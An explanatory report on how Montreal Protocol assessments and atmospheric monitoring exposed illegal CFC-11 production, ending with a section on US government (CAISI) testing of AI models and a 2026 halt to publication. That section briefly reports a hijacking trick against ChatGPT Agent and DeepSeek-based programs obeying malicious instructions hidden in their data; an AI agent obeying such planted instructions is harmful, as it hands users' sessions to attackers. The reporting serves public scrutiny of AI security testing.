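The arithmetic also showed that ending emissions of methyl chloroform would reduce chlorine fastest. This solvent, used for cleaning metal, lasts only about five years in the atmosphere. If emissions stopped, about 86% of it would disappear within ten years, removing around 310 ppt of chlorine. Ending emissions of CFC-12 would remove only about 84 ppt in the same time. A government that wanted chlorine to peak soon therefore had good reason to control methyl chloroform, even though a kilogram of it does much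 less damage than a kilogram of CFC.

### Four assessments and four meetings

Members tightened the treaty after each of the next four scientific assessments. The dates in the table are for developed countries unless marked otherwise, and "zero" allows for some exempted uses.

| Assessment | Meeting | Chemical | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 | CFCs | Half by 1998 | Zero by 2000 |
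| | | Halons | Freeze | Zero by 2000 |
| | | Carbon tetrachloride | None | Zero by 2000 |
| | | Methyl chloroform | None | Zero by 2005 |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 1996 |
| | | Halons | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 1994 |
| | | Carbon tetrachloride | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 1996 |
| | | Methyl chloroform | Zero by 2005 | Zero by 1996 |
| | | HCFCs | None | Zero by 2030 |
| | | Methyl bromide | None | Freeze |
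| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide | Freeze | Zero by 2010 |
| | | HCFCs, developing countries | None | Zero by 2040 |
| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 | HCFC production | None | Freeze in 2004 |
| | | Bromochloromethane | None | Zero by 2002 |

The 1989 assessment concluded that man-made chlorine and bromine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It also warned that the hole would remain unless countries eliminated emissions of the main CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The London meeting set an end date for each of these chemicals.

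Scientists had earlier found ozone losses over the middle latitudes mainly in winter. The 1991 edition reported losses in spring and summer too, when the Sun is stronger and more people are outdoors. At the Copenhagen meeting, governments brought most phase-out dates forward by four years or more and set the first limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes for CFCs that contain some chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere.

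By 1994, the growth of CFCs in the atmosphere was slowing. That year's assessment projected that total chlorine and bromine in the lower atmosphere would peak almost immediately. It estimated that, among the remaining options, ending man-made emissions of methyl bromide in 2001 would reduce the excess chlorine and bromine over the next 50 years by about 13%, and ending HCFC emissions by 2004 would reduce it by about 5%. At Vienna the next year, members agreed to phase out methyl bromide by 2010, nine years later than the date used in that estimate.

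At Vienna, members also settled the dates for developing countries. These countries kept their ten-year delay, but members counted it from the London schedule rather than the stricter Copenhagen one. Developing countries therefore had until 2010 to end their use of CFCs, 14 years after developed countries.

The 1998 assessment reported that the combined chlorine and bromine in the lower atmosphere had peaked in about 1994. It found few remaining options that would speed recovery by much. The measures adopted at Beijing were correspondingly small. Factories in developed countries could still legally make some CFCs for developing countries after 1996, and one of the measures cut this production in steps to zero in 2010.

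### Did the assessments cause the tightening?

According to the treaty text, members adopted these adjustments "on the basis of assessments". That is the legally required formula, and it does not show that governments would have decided differently without the reports. The dates in the table look persuasive, but the treaty sets the timetable for assessments, so a meeting that tightened controls was likely to have one shortly before it. Members also tightened controls without a new assessment. At Montreal in 1997 they brought the end date for methyl bromide in developed countries forward to 2005, and set 2015 for developing countries, as EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* records. (EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

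In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end its use of CFCs by 2000, and in May governments meeting in Helsinki declared the same aim. The panels didn't finish their reports until later that year, so the 1989 assessment can't explain why governments first wanted to end CFCs, although the Ozone Trends Panel's 1988 findings may. The 1989 assessment more plausibly explains the controls on methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, two chemicals that had received far less political attention.

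The pattern was similar before Copenhagen. At a press conference in February 1992, NASA scientists announced very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and said that an ozone hole could form there. Within days, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995. A severe Arctic hole did not appear that winter. The American decision followed both the 1991 assessment and the press conference, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

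Political scientists have proposed at least three explanations for the treaty's success. Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. In his account, this network included atmospheric scientists and officials at EPA, the State Department and UNEP, who advised governments, wrote proposals and stayed in contact across borders. He argues that countries where its members had more influence acted earlier, and that this helps explain why the United States pressed for controls before most of Europe did.

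Karen Litfin (1994), in *Ozone Discourses*, objects that the science did not point to one policy. In 1987 the same evidence was compatible with a freeze, a 50% cut or a complete phase-out. She argues that how the evidence was framed, and by whom, mattered more. She gives much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", people who translated research into terms that suited a policy. Chlorine loading is one of her best examples. EPA analysts used it to shift the discussion from disputed models of future ozone loss to the quantity of chlorine, which anyone could calculate.

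Litfin is right that this framing was a choice. The calculation is hard to dispute, but it does not give a safe level of chlorine. Many advocates used 2 parts per billion, roughly the level when the Antarctic hole first appeared, and meeting that target requires a near-total phase-out. Someone who cared only about ozone over populated areas might have accepted a higher level. But the framing worked partly because the numbers behind it were public and correct. European chemical companies had every reason to point out a serious error if they found one.

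In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson puts more weight on the technical panel. He agrees that scientific assessments mattered, especially before 1987. But once governments accepted that chlorine was dangerous, the main question was how fast industry could give up the chemicals containing it, which the technical panel could answer and atmospheric scientists could not. In 1989 the panel judged that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000 with technology that was available or nearly so. By 1991 it thought that developed countries could eliminate nearly all use several years sooner.

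Parson argues that the committees gave good advice and also brought together engineers from companies with the same problem, who found solutions as they worked. Electronics firms, for instance, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and had expected it to be very hard to replace. Several then developed water-based cleaners, or soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary, and shared the results. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992. Each success let the panel report that faster cuts were feasible. Governments then tightened the limits, which gave other firms a reason to look for substitutes.

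The differences between chemicals help test these accounts. If damage to ozone had decided the dates, halons and methyl bromide should both have been phased out early, since bromine is so destructive. Halons were phased out first, in 1994. The science of halons had changed little since London, but the technical committee had found that fire services could recycle existing stocks for essential uses. Methyl bromide was phased out much later. The 1994 assessment identified controlling it as the largest remaining gain among the options above, but farmers had no single substitute that worked for every crop and pest. The date for HCFCs was later still because companies needed them to replace CFCs.

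This comparison supports Parson's account of the 1990s. It is weaker evidence against Haas and Litfin, who were mainly explaining how governments first came to accept strict controls. A government needs a reason to stop using a chemical as well as engineers' advice on how quickly it could stop.

A shared estimate of the risk made agreement possible, but money and trade mattered as well. China and India stayed out in 1987 because they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused, not because they had a rival theory of the ozone layer. They wanted the cost shared before they joined. The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to meet developing countries' agreed extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Countries that stayed out also faced a ban on importing the main controlled chemicals from members, which took full effect in 1993.

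### What the regime keeps confidential

The atmospheric science is almost entirely open, unlike industrial information. The Ozone Secretariat posts the panels' presentations online, and its listing for one meeting also includes statements by China, Iran and the United States.

Under Article 7, each member must report its production, imports and exports of every controlled chemical within nine months of the end of the year. Some countries have only one or two factories making a given chemical, so competitors could work out from the national figure how much a particular company produces. Members therefore agreed at Helsinki in 1989 that a government could mark its data as confidential. The secretariat combines confidential figures with others before it publishes them.

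The public usually sees a national total for a group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys compared with CFC-11. CFC-113, for example, has a weight of 0.8, so a published total of 100 weighted tonnes could mean 100 tonnes of CFC-11, 125 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mixture. Readers can check whether a country has met its limit, since the limits use the same weighted totals, but they can't work out what each factory made.

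Under the Helsinki decision, a member government can apply in writing to see other members' confidential data if it promises to keep them secret. This resembles the way allies share classified information, but any member can apply, including a commercial or political rival.

From the 1970s, the main CFC producers sent their sales data to an independent accounting firm, which added up the figures and released only the totals. Scientists used these totals to estimate emissions. They had to trust the companies and the accountants, although they could roughly check their estimates against measurements of the air.

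### Industry experts on the technical committees

The most important private information is what engineers know about which substitutes failed in testing, what a new production line costs and how soon a company could convert. Technical committees need this knowledge, which never appears in a data report, and many of the people who have it work for companies that make or use the chemicals. Governments nominate the panel's members, and the co-chairs of the panel and its committees appoint many of the other experts.

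One objection is that the committee members have a stake in the answer. A company that sells the old chemical gains if the committee decides that no substitute is ready, and a company that sells a substitute gains if the committee decides that one is. Outsiders can read the committee's report, but they often can't see the tests and costs behind it, just as readers of an intelligence estimate often can't see the evidence behind it.

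Defenders of the system, including Parson, reply that committees without industry experts would know too little to be useful. They add that the experts come from firms with opposing interests, so if a refrigerator maker exaggerates how hard a change is, a competitor that has already made it is likely to object. Companies also had a selfish reason to send capable people, since the committees were a good place to learn about new methods early. Governments make the decisions, and the committees only advise them.

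This reply is good where firms disagree but weaker where they share an interest. In the early 1990s most large chemical and refrigeration companies favoured HFCs, which they could patent or sell at a good price. Hydrocarbons such as butane were cheap and did not harm the ozone layer, but manufacturers considered them too flammable for household refrigerators. Competition between the established firms had not been enough to get this option developed. In 1992 Greenpeace worked with DKK Scharfenstein, a struggling manufacturer in the former East Germany, to produce a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and large German manufacturers adopted the technology soon afterwards.

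Methyl bromide caused a longer argument. Members allowed "critical uses" to continue after 2005 if a country could show that it had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and a committee assessed the requests. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, many of them for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In *From Precaution to Profit*, Brian Gareau (2013) argues that the process came to protect American growers from economic harm at the expense of the ozone layer. Growers had wide latitude to argue that alternatives were not economically feasible, because they were the best source of information on their own costs.

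Members later adopted a code of conduct and stricter disclosure rules. Experts on the technical panel and its committees now declare their employers and financial interests, and may have to withdraw from some discussions. Disclosure lets readers judge where bias is likely, but it doesn't reveal the confidential information. The better safeguard is that many technical judgements are eventually tested. When the panel said in 1991 that industry could give up CFCs early, governments acted on the advice, and within a few years everyone could see that refrigerators worked without them.

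Scientists can check production reports against atmospheric measurements. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and members must report the emissions from each facility. At the members' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the scientific and technical panels said that atmospheric measurements still implied larger emissions than members had reported. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged each other to share emissions estimates based on observations, though sharing is voluntary.

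At the same meeting, members discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. They could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. Measurements from distant stations can show that the world is emitting more than governments report, but scientists need stations closer to the source to find out which country is responsible.

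## How published measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 production, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, scientists who monitor the air at remote sites reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally. A year later, researchers used two stations near China to trace much of the extra CFC-11 to the country's eastern provinces. Under the Montreal Protocol, every country should have stopped producing CFC-11 by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements, most of which came from the United States and China's neighbours, therefore contradicted official figures. China nevertheless joined the other members in acting on the findings.

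### Working out emissions from the air

Scientists can't measure the world's CFC-11 emissions directly. They measure the concentration of the gas and how fast it changes, then rearrange the equation used earlier for CFC-12:

E = dC/dt + C/τ

A year's CFC-11 emissions equal the change in its concentration over that year plus the amount the atmosphere destroys. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years on average, so without emissions its concentration would fall by about 2% a year. The actual fall is slower because old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas left in them, which scientists call the "bank". As the bank runs down, the leaks should shrink and the concentration should fall faster.

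After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 fell more slowly. The calculation below uses an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, which is within the accepted range, and treats 1 ppt as about 24,000 tonnes.

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Destroyed each year (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.3 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| Measured fall each year | 2.1 ppt | 1.0 ppt |
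| Emissions each year (destroyed minus fall) | 2.2 ppt | 3.0 ppt |
| Emissions in tonnes | 53,000 | 72,000 |

Emissions rose by about 19,000 tonnes a year on these figures. The estimate is rough because it treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box.

CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. Over that range, the emissions estimate for 2002–2012 varies from 87,000 tonnes down to 38,000, but the rise only varies from 17,000 to 20,000. Someone who doubted the lifetime could therefore dispute the total but would still have to explain the increase.

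### The evidence for new production

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements from NOAA's global network. At 12 remote sites, staff fill pairs of flasks about once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction. A laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analyses the air in the flasks on two different instruments. Six sites also have automatic instruments that test the air several times a day. All three measurement systems showed the slowdown in CFC-11's decline.

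The team used a model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately. They estimated that CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000 (one standard deviation).

Montzka and colleagues considered three explanations other than new production. The first was a change in the winds. CFC-11 breaks down only after air currents carry it into the stratosphere, so a weaker circulation would leave more of it in the lower atmosphere even if emissions stayed the same. The team ran atmospheric models using the recorded weather. When it held emissions constant after 2012, the modelled concentration fell faster than the measured one, so the weather could not account for the whole slowdown. But the team acknowledged that the weather might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions.

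Comparing the hemispheres supported the case for higher emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the concentration is slightly higher in the north. That difference grew by about 50% after 2012, while none of the simulations with constant emissions showed an increase.

Faster leaks from the bank were another possibility. The bank held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, mostly in foam, so a modest increase in the leak rate would matter. To explain the measurements, however, the share leaking each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings releases some CFC-11, but these emissions should rise slowly, starting in the developed countries that used the most in the 1970s. US emissions instead fell between 2008 and 2014.

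Finally, factories can produce CFC-11 by accident when they make other chemicals, such as HCFC-22. The team expected the amounts to be small and factories to capture most of the gas.

This left unreported production as the most likely cause. The argument relied mainly on ruling out other causes, but air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave a more direct clue. In autumn, the winds there often bring pollution from Asia. After 2012, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa began to rise and fall together with industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. This suggested that the CFC-11 also came from eastern Asia, but Hawaii is too far away for the samples to identify a country.

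A second network with its own stations and instruments, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), provided a check. The treaty's 2018 scientific assessment included AGAGE data and put the rise at about 10,000 tonnes a year, slightly less than the NOAA estimate. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) later combined data from both networks and corrected for the weather. It found a rise of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 7,000, and concluded that the weather was unlikely to have caused as much of it as the first paper had allowed.

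Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the *Nature* paper reporting the increase did not appear until May 2018. At scientific meetings in 2016, Montzka's group was still asking whether air movements could explain the slowdown in CFC-11's decline. Waiting made the conclusion more reliable but gave illegal producers several more years to operate.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The monitoring stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on Hateruma, a Japanese island east of Taiwan, are close enough to China to record pollution from individual regions. They measure the background concentration when the wind comes off the open ocean, and their readings spike when it comes from an industrial area. At Gosan, the CFC-11 spikes grew larger after 2012, and some reached 50 to 70 ppt above the background.

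A high reading could come from a small source nearby or a large one further away. To tell them apart, researchers use weather records to model where the air has been. For each reading y, the model gives an equation of this form:

y = b + h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + h₃x₃ + …

Here b is the background concentration, each x is the unknown emission rate of one area on the map, and each h is how strongly that area affects the station under that day's winds. One equation cannot determine all the unknown rates, but because the wind keeps changing, thousands of readings together show which map of emissions fits best. The estimates are least reliable for areas whose air rarely reaches a station.

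Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied this method to both stations. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as the researchers also explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found no significant increase elsewhere, but could check only regions with suitable measurements. Even in China, the two stations mainly cover an eastern area with about 35% of the country's population.

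Measurements of other chemicals later strengthened the case that factories in eastern China were making CFC-11. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, some of which escapes. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back. CFC-11 leaking from old foam would not explain this rise and fall.

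### The foam factories

The air measurements could not show who was using the gas, so that evidence came from campaigners and journalists. After the first paper appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, began investigating in China. EIA's *Montreal Protocol takes steps to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* identifies the likely cause of the emissions as illegal production and use of CFC-11 for polyurethane insulation, where the gas forms the bubbles in the foam. The *New York Times* also reported that Chinese foam makers were using it. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, which announced the 2019 study, mentions both investigations and acknowledges that the study could not identify the industry responsible.

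EIA has an interest in drawing attention to environmental crime, and a few factory visits cannot establish a national total. But its evidence did not depend on wind models or the lifetime of CFC-11. The treaty's technical panel examined possible sources separately and also judged insulating foam the most likely use.

### How the members and China responded

At a working meeting in July 2018, the treaty's members agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions", according to IISD (2018), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. In November they met in Quito to decide what to do. IISD's record of the meeting, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 November 2018* (2018), reports that China's delegates asked how scientists had estimated the quantity of CFC-11 and why the technical panel's figures for foam differed from China's national data.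 The delegates also said that officials had carried out 1,172 inspections and brought a number of companies to justice for making or using CFC-11.

China's questions were reasonable, though they may have been partly defensive. The first paper had said that weather might explain half the rise, and the study locating the emissions in eastern China did not appear for another six months. Because the methods were public, the scientific panel could answer questions about them in front of the other members. China supported the proposed decision and offered to hold a seminar on compliance.

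The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, which the members adopted unanimously, asks the scientific panel for a special report on the emissions and the technical panel for one on possible sources. It also asks all members to enforce the phase-out and to report possible breaches to the secretariat. The text does not mention China. This made it easier for China to support, but it also meant the decision made no specific demand of the country where much of the gas probably came from.

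The scientific panel delayed its report from late 2020 to early 2021 so it could include new measurements. Independent scientists reviewed the report twice. Bo Yao, from China, was an author, and Jianxin Hu, of Peking University, was on the advisory group, so Chinese experts could challenge the analysis before the panel published it.

China announced tougher enforcement and carried out more inspections in 2019. Officials closed some illegal plants, but the production they found was small compared with the emissions scientists had calculated. Either the inspectors missed most of the illegal production or much of it had already stopped.

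### The fall in emissions

Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 reported that emissions had dropped. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. The margins on the yearly totals are wider because they include uncertainty about the lifetime of CFC-11, which affects every year in much the same way and so has little effect on the difference between years. In late 2019 and early 2020, the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1% a year, the fastest decline since measurements began in the 1970s. The change began too early for the Covid-19 pandemic to explain it. Eastern China accounted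 for roughly 60% of the decline in emissions, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

The 2018 paper and the inspections probably helped reduce CFC-11 emissions, but the measurements can't show by how much. Production may have started to fall before the paper was published, with foam makers using up their stocks afterwards. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions dropped in about 2017. But global CFC-11 emissions were still high in 2018 and fell sharply in 2019, the first full year after the inspections began.

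Stopping the emissions early limited the delay to ozone recovery. According to the 2018 assessment, if total emissions had stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, chlorine and bromine over the poles would have taken about 20 years longer to return to their 1980 level. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the extra emissions up to 2019 would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by only 0.5 to 3.1 years.

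### Why China could not easily dismiss the finding

China had no control over the most important measurements, because its factories' emissions blew across the sea to monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Similarly, Z.ai could not stop CAISI from testing an AI model that anyone could download.

The two global networks had used separate instruments and reached similar results, and a satellite and a Swiss mountain station had also recorded the slowdown. A Chinese official might still have suspected the data, since the United States ran one global network and two of its allies ran the nearby stations, but China could check the data itself. It had collected weekly samples at seven sites since 2010, using the same type of instrument as AGAGE. If those samples had contradicted the foreign measurements, China would have had good reason to publish them.

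Not all the data were open. AGAGE posted the Gosan readings online, but the panel's 2021 station list shows that public data centres did not hold the data from Hateruma or from Shangdianzi, a station near Beijing. The 2021 study of eastern China did release the Hateruma data it used. Shangdianzi's CFC-11 readings could not have settled the matter anyway, because local contamination had made them unusable since mid-2011.

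The finding was also fairly easy for China to accept, because the suspects were companies breaking Chinese law and the government could present itself as the enforcer. China had received money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC industry, which gave donors a reason to press for answers and China a reason to protect its reputation. China might have resisted evidence of a secret state programme much more strongly, even if the measurements had been equally good.

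### What the measurements left unresolved

Neither the air measurements nor the scientific panel's report identified a producer. Scientists don't know how much CFC-11 the factories made. Much of the gas used in foam stays there for decades, so production may have been two to four times as large as the extra emissions. NOAA's factsheet estimates that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of stored CFC-11.

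The return to earlier emission levels also does not prove that production ended. Leaks from old products should have kept shrinking after 2010, so emissions in 2019 should have been below those of 2008–2012. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated the remaining excess in 2019 at 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes, depending on how quickly the bank (the CFC-11 still held in old products) was leaking. EIA (2021) cited these unknowns when it called for better data on emissions and banks.

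On the central estimate, about 40% of the global rise has no identified source. It may have come from parts of China that the two island stations cover poorly, or from another country. The panel's 2021 list of ground stations sampling CFC-11 includes none in mainland Africa, South America or India. Coverage of China has improved since then. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a study of carbon tetrachloride, used two sites in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from eastern China.

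The monitoring also depends on a few governments. The United States pays for NOAA's network, and NASA is a major funder of AGAGE, which Britain and Australia also support. South Korean research grants helped pay for the work at Gosan, and Japan's environment ministry partly funded Hateruma. At Quito, the US delegation complained that outside bodies had detected the problem even though the treaty's members were responsible for monitoring emissions.

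In 2024 the members recognised a small trust fund under the Vienna Convention as a suitable way to pay for monitoring controlled chemicals, as WMO (2025) reports. The fund had previously supported ozone observations, mostly in poorer countries. By July 2026 its advisory committee had identified eight potentially suitable locations for new monitoring, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the Ozone Secretariat had presented an online tool for estimating the costs.

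## US government tests of AI models and the halt to publication

Foreign monitoring stations could detect CFC-11 emissions from China without China's permission, but a government that wants to test an unreleased AI model usually has to ask the developer. In the United States, CAISI makes most of these requests. It published reports on two American models in late 2024 and has since tested many others without publishing a similar report on any.

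### The joint reports of 2024

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test the companies' models before and after release. It then tested one model from each jointly with AISI, its British counterpart. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, four weeks after the model. The report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December, about two weeks after that model.

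Both reports described the tests and compared the scores with those of other models. On 40 public hacking exercises, for example, o1 solved 45%, while the best of the comparison models solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography exercises that none of the others solved. The testers warned that their time and resources were limited, so the models might be capable of more than the tests showed. Since the exercises were public and customers could use both models, outside researchers could repeat part of the work.

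### Dividing the tests between agencies

President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, which had a classified annex, divided the testing among agencies. The Commerce Department, through the institute, would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, would run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum required the institute to report its findings to the president and to warn developers of serious dangers, but did not require a public report.

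The agencies still needed to work together, because the people who know most about a weapon rarely know most about testing AI. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Their expertise can improve an unclassified test without the test revealing what they know, but outside readers can't tell how much that expertise influenced the result.

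Secrecy is easiest to justify for tests of AI models on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret as soon as anyone, including a private company, produces it. A model's correct answer about weapon design could therefore be classified, and most of the AI company's staff would not be allowed to learn whether it was correct.

Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment to see whether it would reveal anything useful to a bomb maker. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the results.

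They did publish some information about a safeguard that came out of the partnership. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter caught about 95% of the harmful requests in a set of several hundred artificial prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it later flagged some harmless conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. Outsiders have only Anthropic's report as evidence for the 95% figure, and they know less about the risk than about the filter meant to reduce it.

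### Forty evaluations, about five reports

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST says developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on the models they give CAISI, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

Companies have reasons to want such tests kept private. Attackers would most like to have the version without safeguards, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. Confidential testing can also make a product safer, because the company can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI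 fixed them within one business day and described them publicly afterwards.

NIST wrote in its May announcement that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models. Some publications have since misreported this figure. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, described the evaluations as a "public track record of more than forty evaluations", but CAISI had published about five reports on named models by June 2026. Two were the joint reports of 2024. The others covered several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which CAISI evaluated that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

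The last three of these reports were about Chinese models, so when CAISI was told to stop publishing, it had not published a report on an American model for about 18 months. The public had never seen most of the results, so it lost less in June 2026 than readers might infer from the figure of 40.

On 11 May Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that officials told CAISI staff to take the page down without explaining why. The page contained no test results, so an information hazard is unlikely to be the reason.

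### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for classified cyber tests and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of them. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal*'s account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including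 Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Some also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

There are reasonable arguments for pausing publication. If CAISI published a cyber score for every new American model, outsiders could estimate the classified threshold by comparing the scores of models the government restricted with those of models it didn't. A report might also show attackers which model to try first. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and some might stop if they expected an unflattering report.

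But these concerns apply much more to detailed methods and unreleased models than to a score for a model already on sale. Companies publish their own scores when they release a model, and anyone who can use the model can run a public test on it. Withholding CAISI's score therefore mostly removes a check on the company's figures.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He sent copies to the heads of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. It had also warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. (In the 2025 tests, programs built on one DeepSeek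 model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their data.)

Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He asked officials only to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He cited the *Journal* article in a footnote as his source for the halt, so even a senator seems to have learned of it from a newspaper. In the ozone hearings of 1986, by contrast, senators could question the scientists in public and order the latest assessment by post.

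### Reports on Chinese models return

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, less than six weeks after news of the halt. Six days later it published a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, done jointly with AISI, and on 17 September an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. NIST's list of CAISI news also includes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft advice, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much a model helps its users. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But up to early December 2026, the list includes no new report on an American model.

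Results for American models do appear in the reports on Chinese models, as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for two hard cyber tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build an attack on it, earning points for each stage it reaches. CTF-Archive is a collection of hacking puzzles.

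| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so these scores show more of what the models can do than an ordinary customer would see. This report about a Chinese competitor therefore includes some of the US government's view of GPT-5.5.

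Officials have not explained why reports on Chinese models could resume. One possible reason is that secrecy achieves little when anyone can download a model and test it. Another is that the reports show American companies in the lead, which suits the administration. The three reports are consistent with both explanations. A CAISI report on an American open-weight model would help distinguish between the two explanations, but none has appeared.

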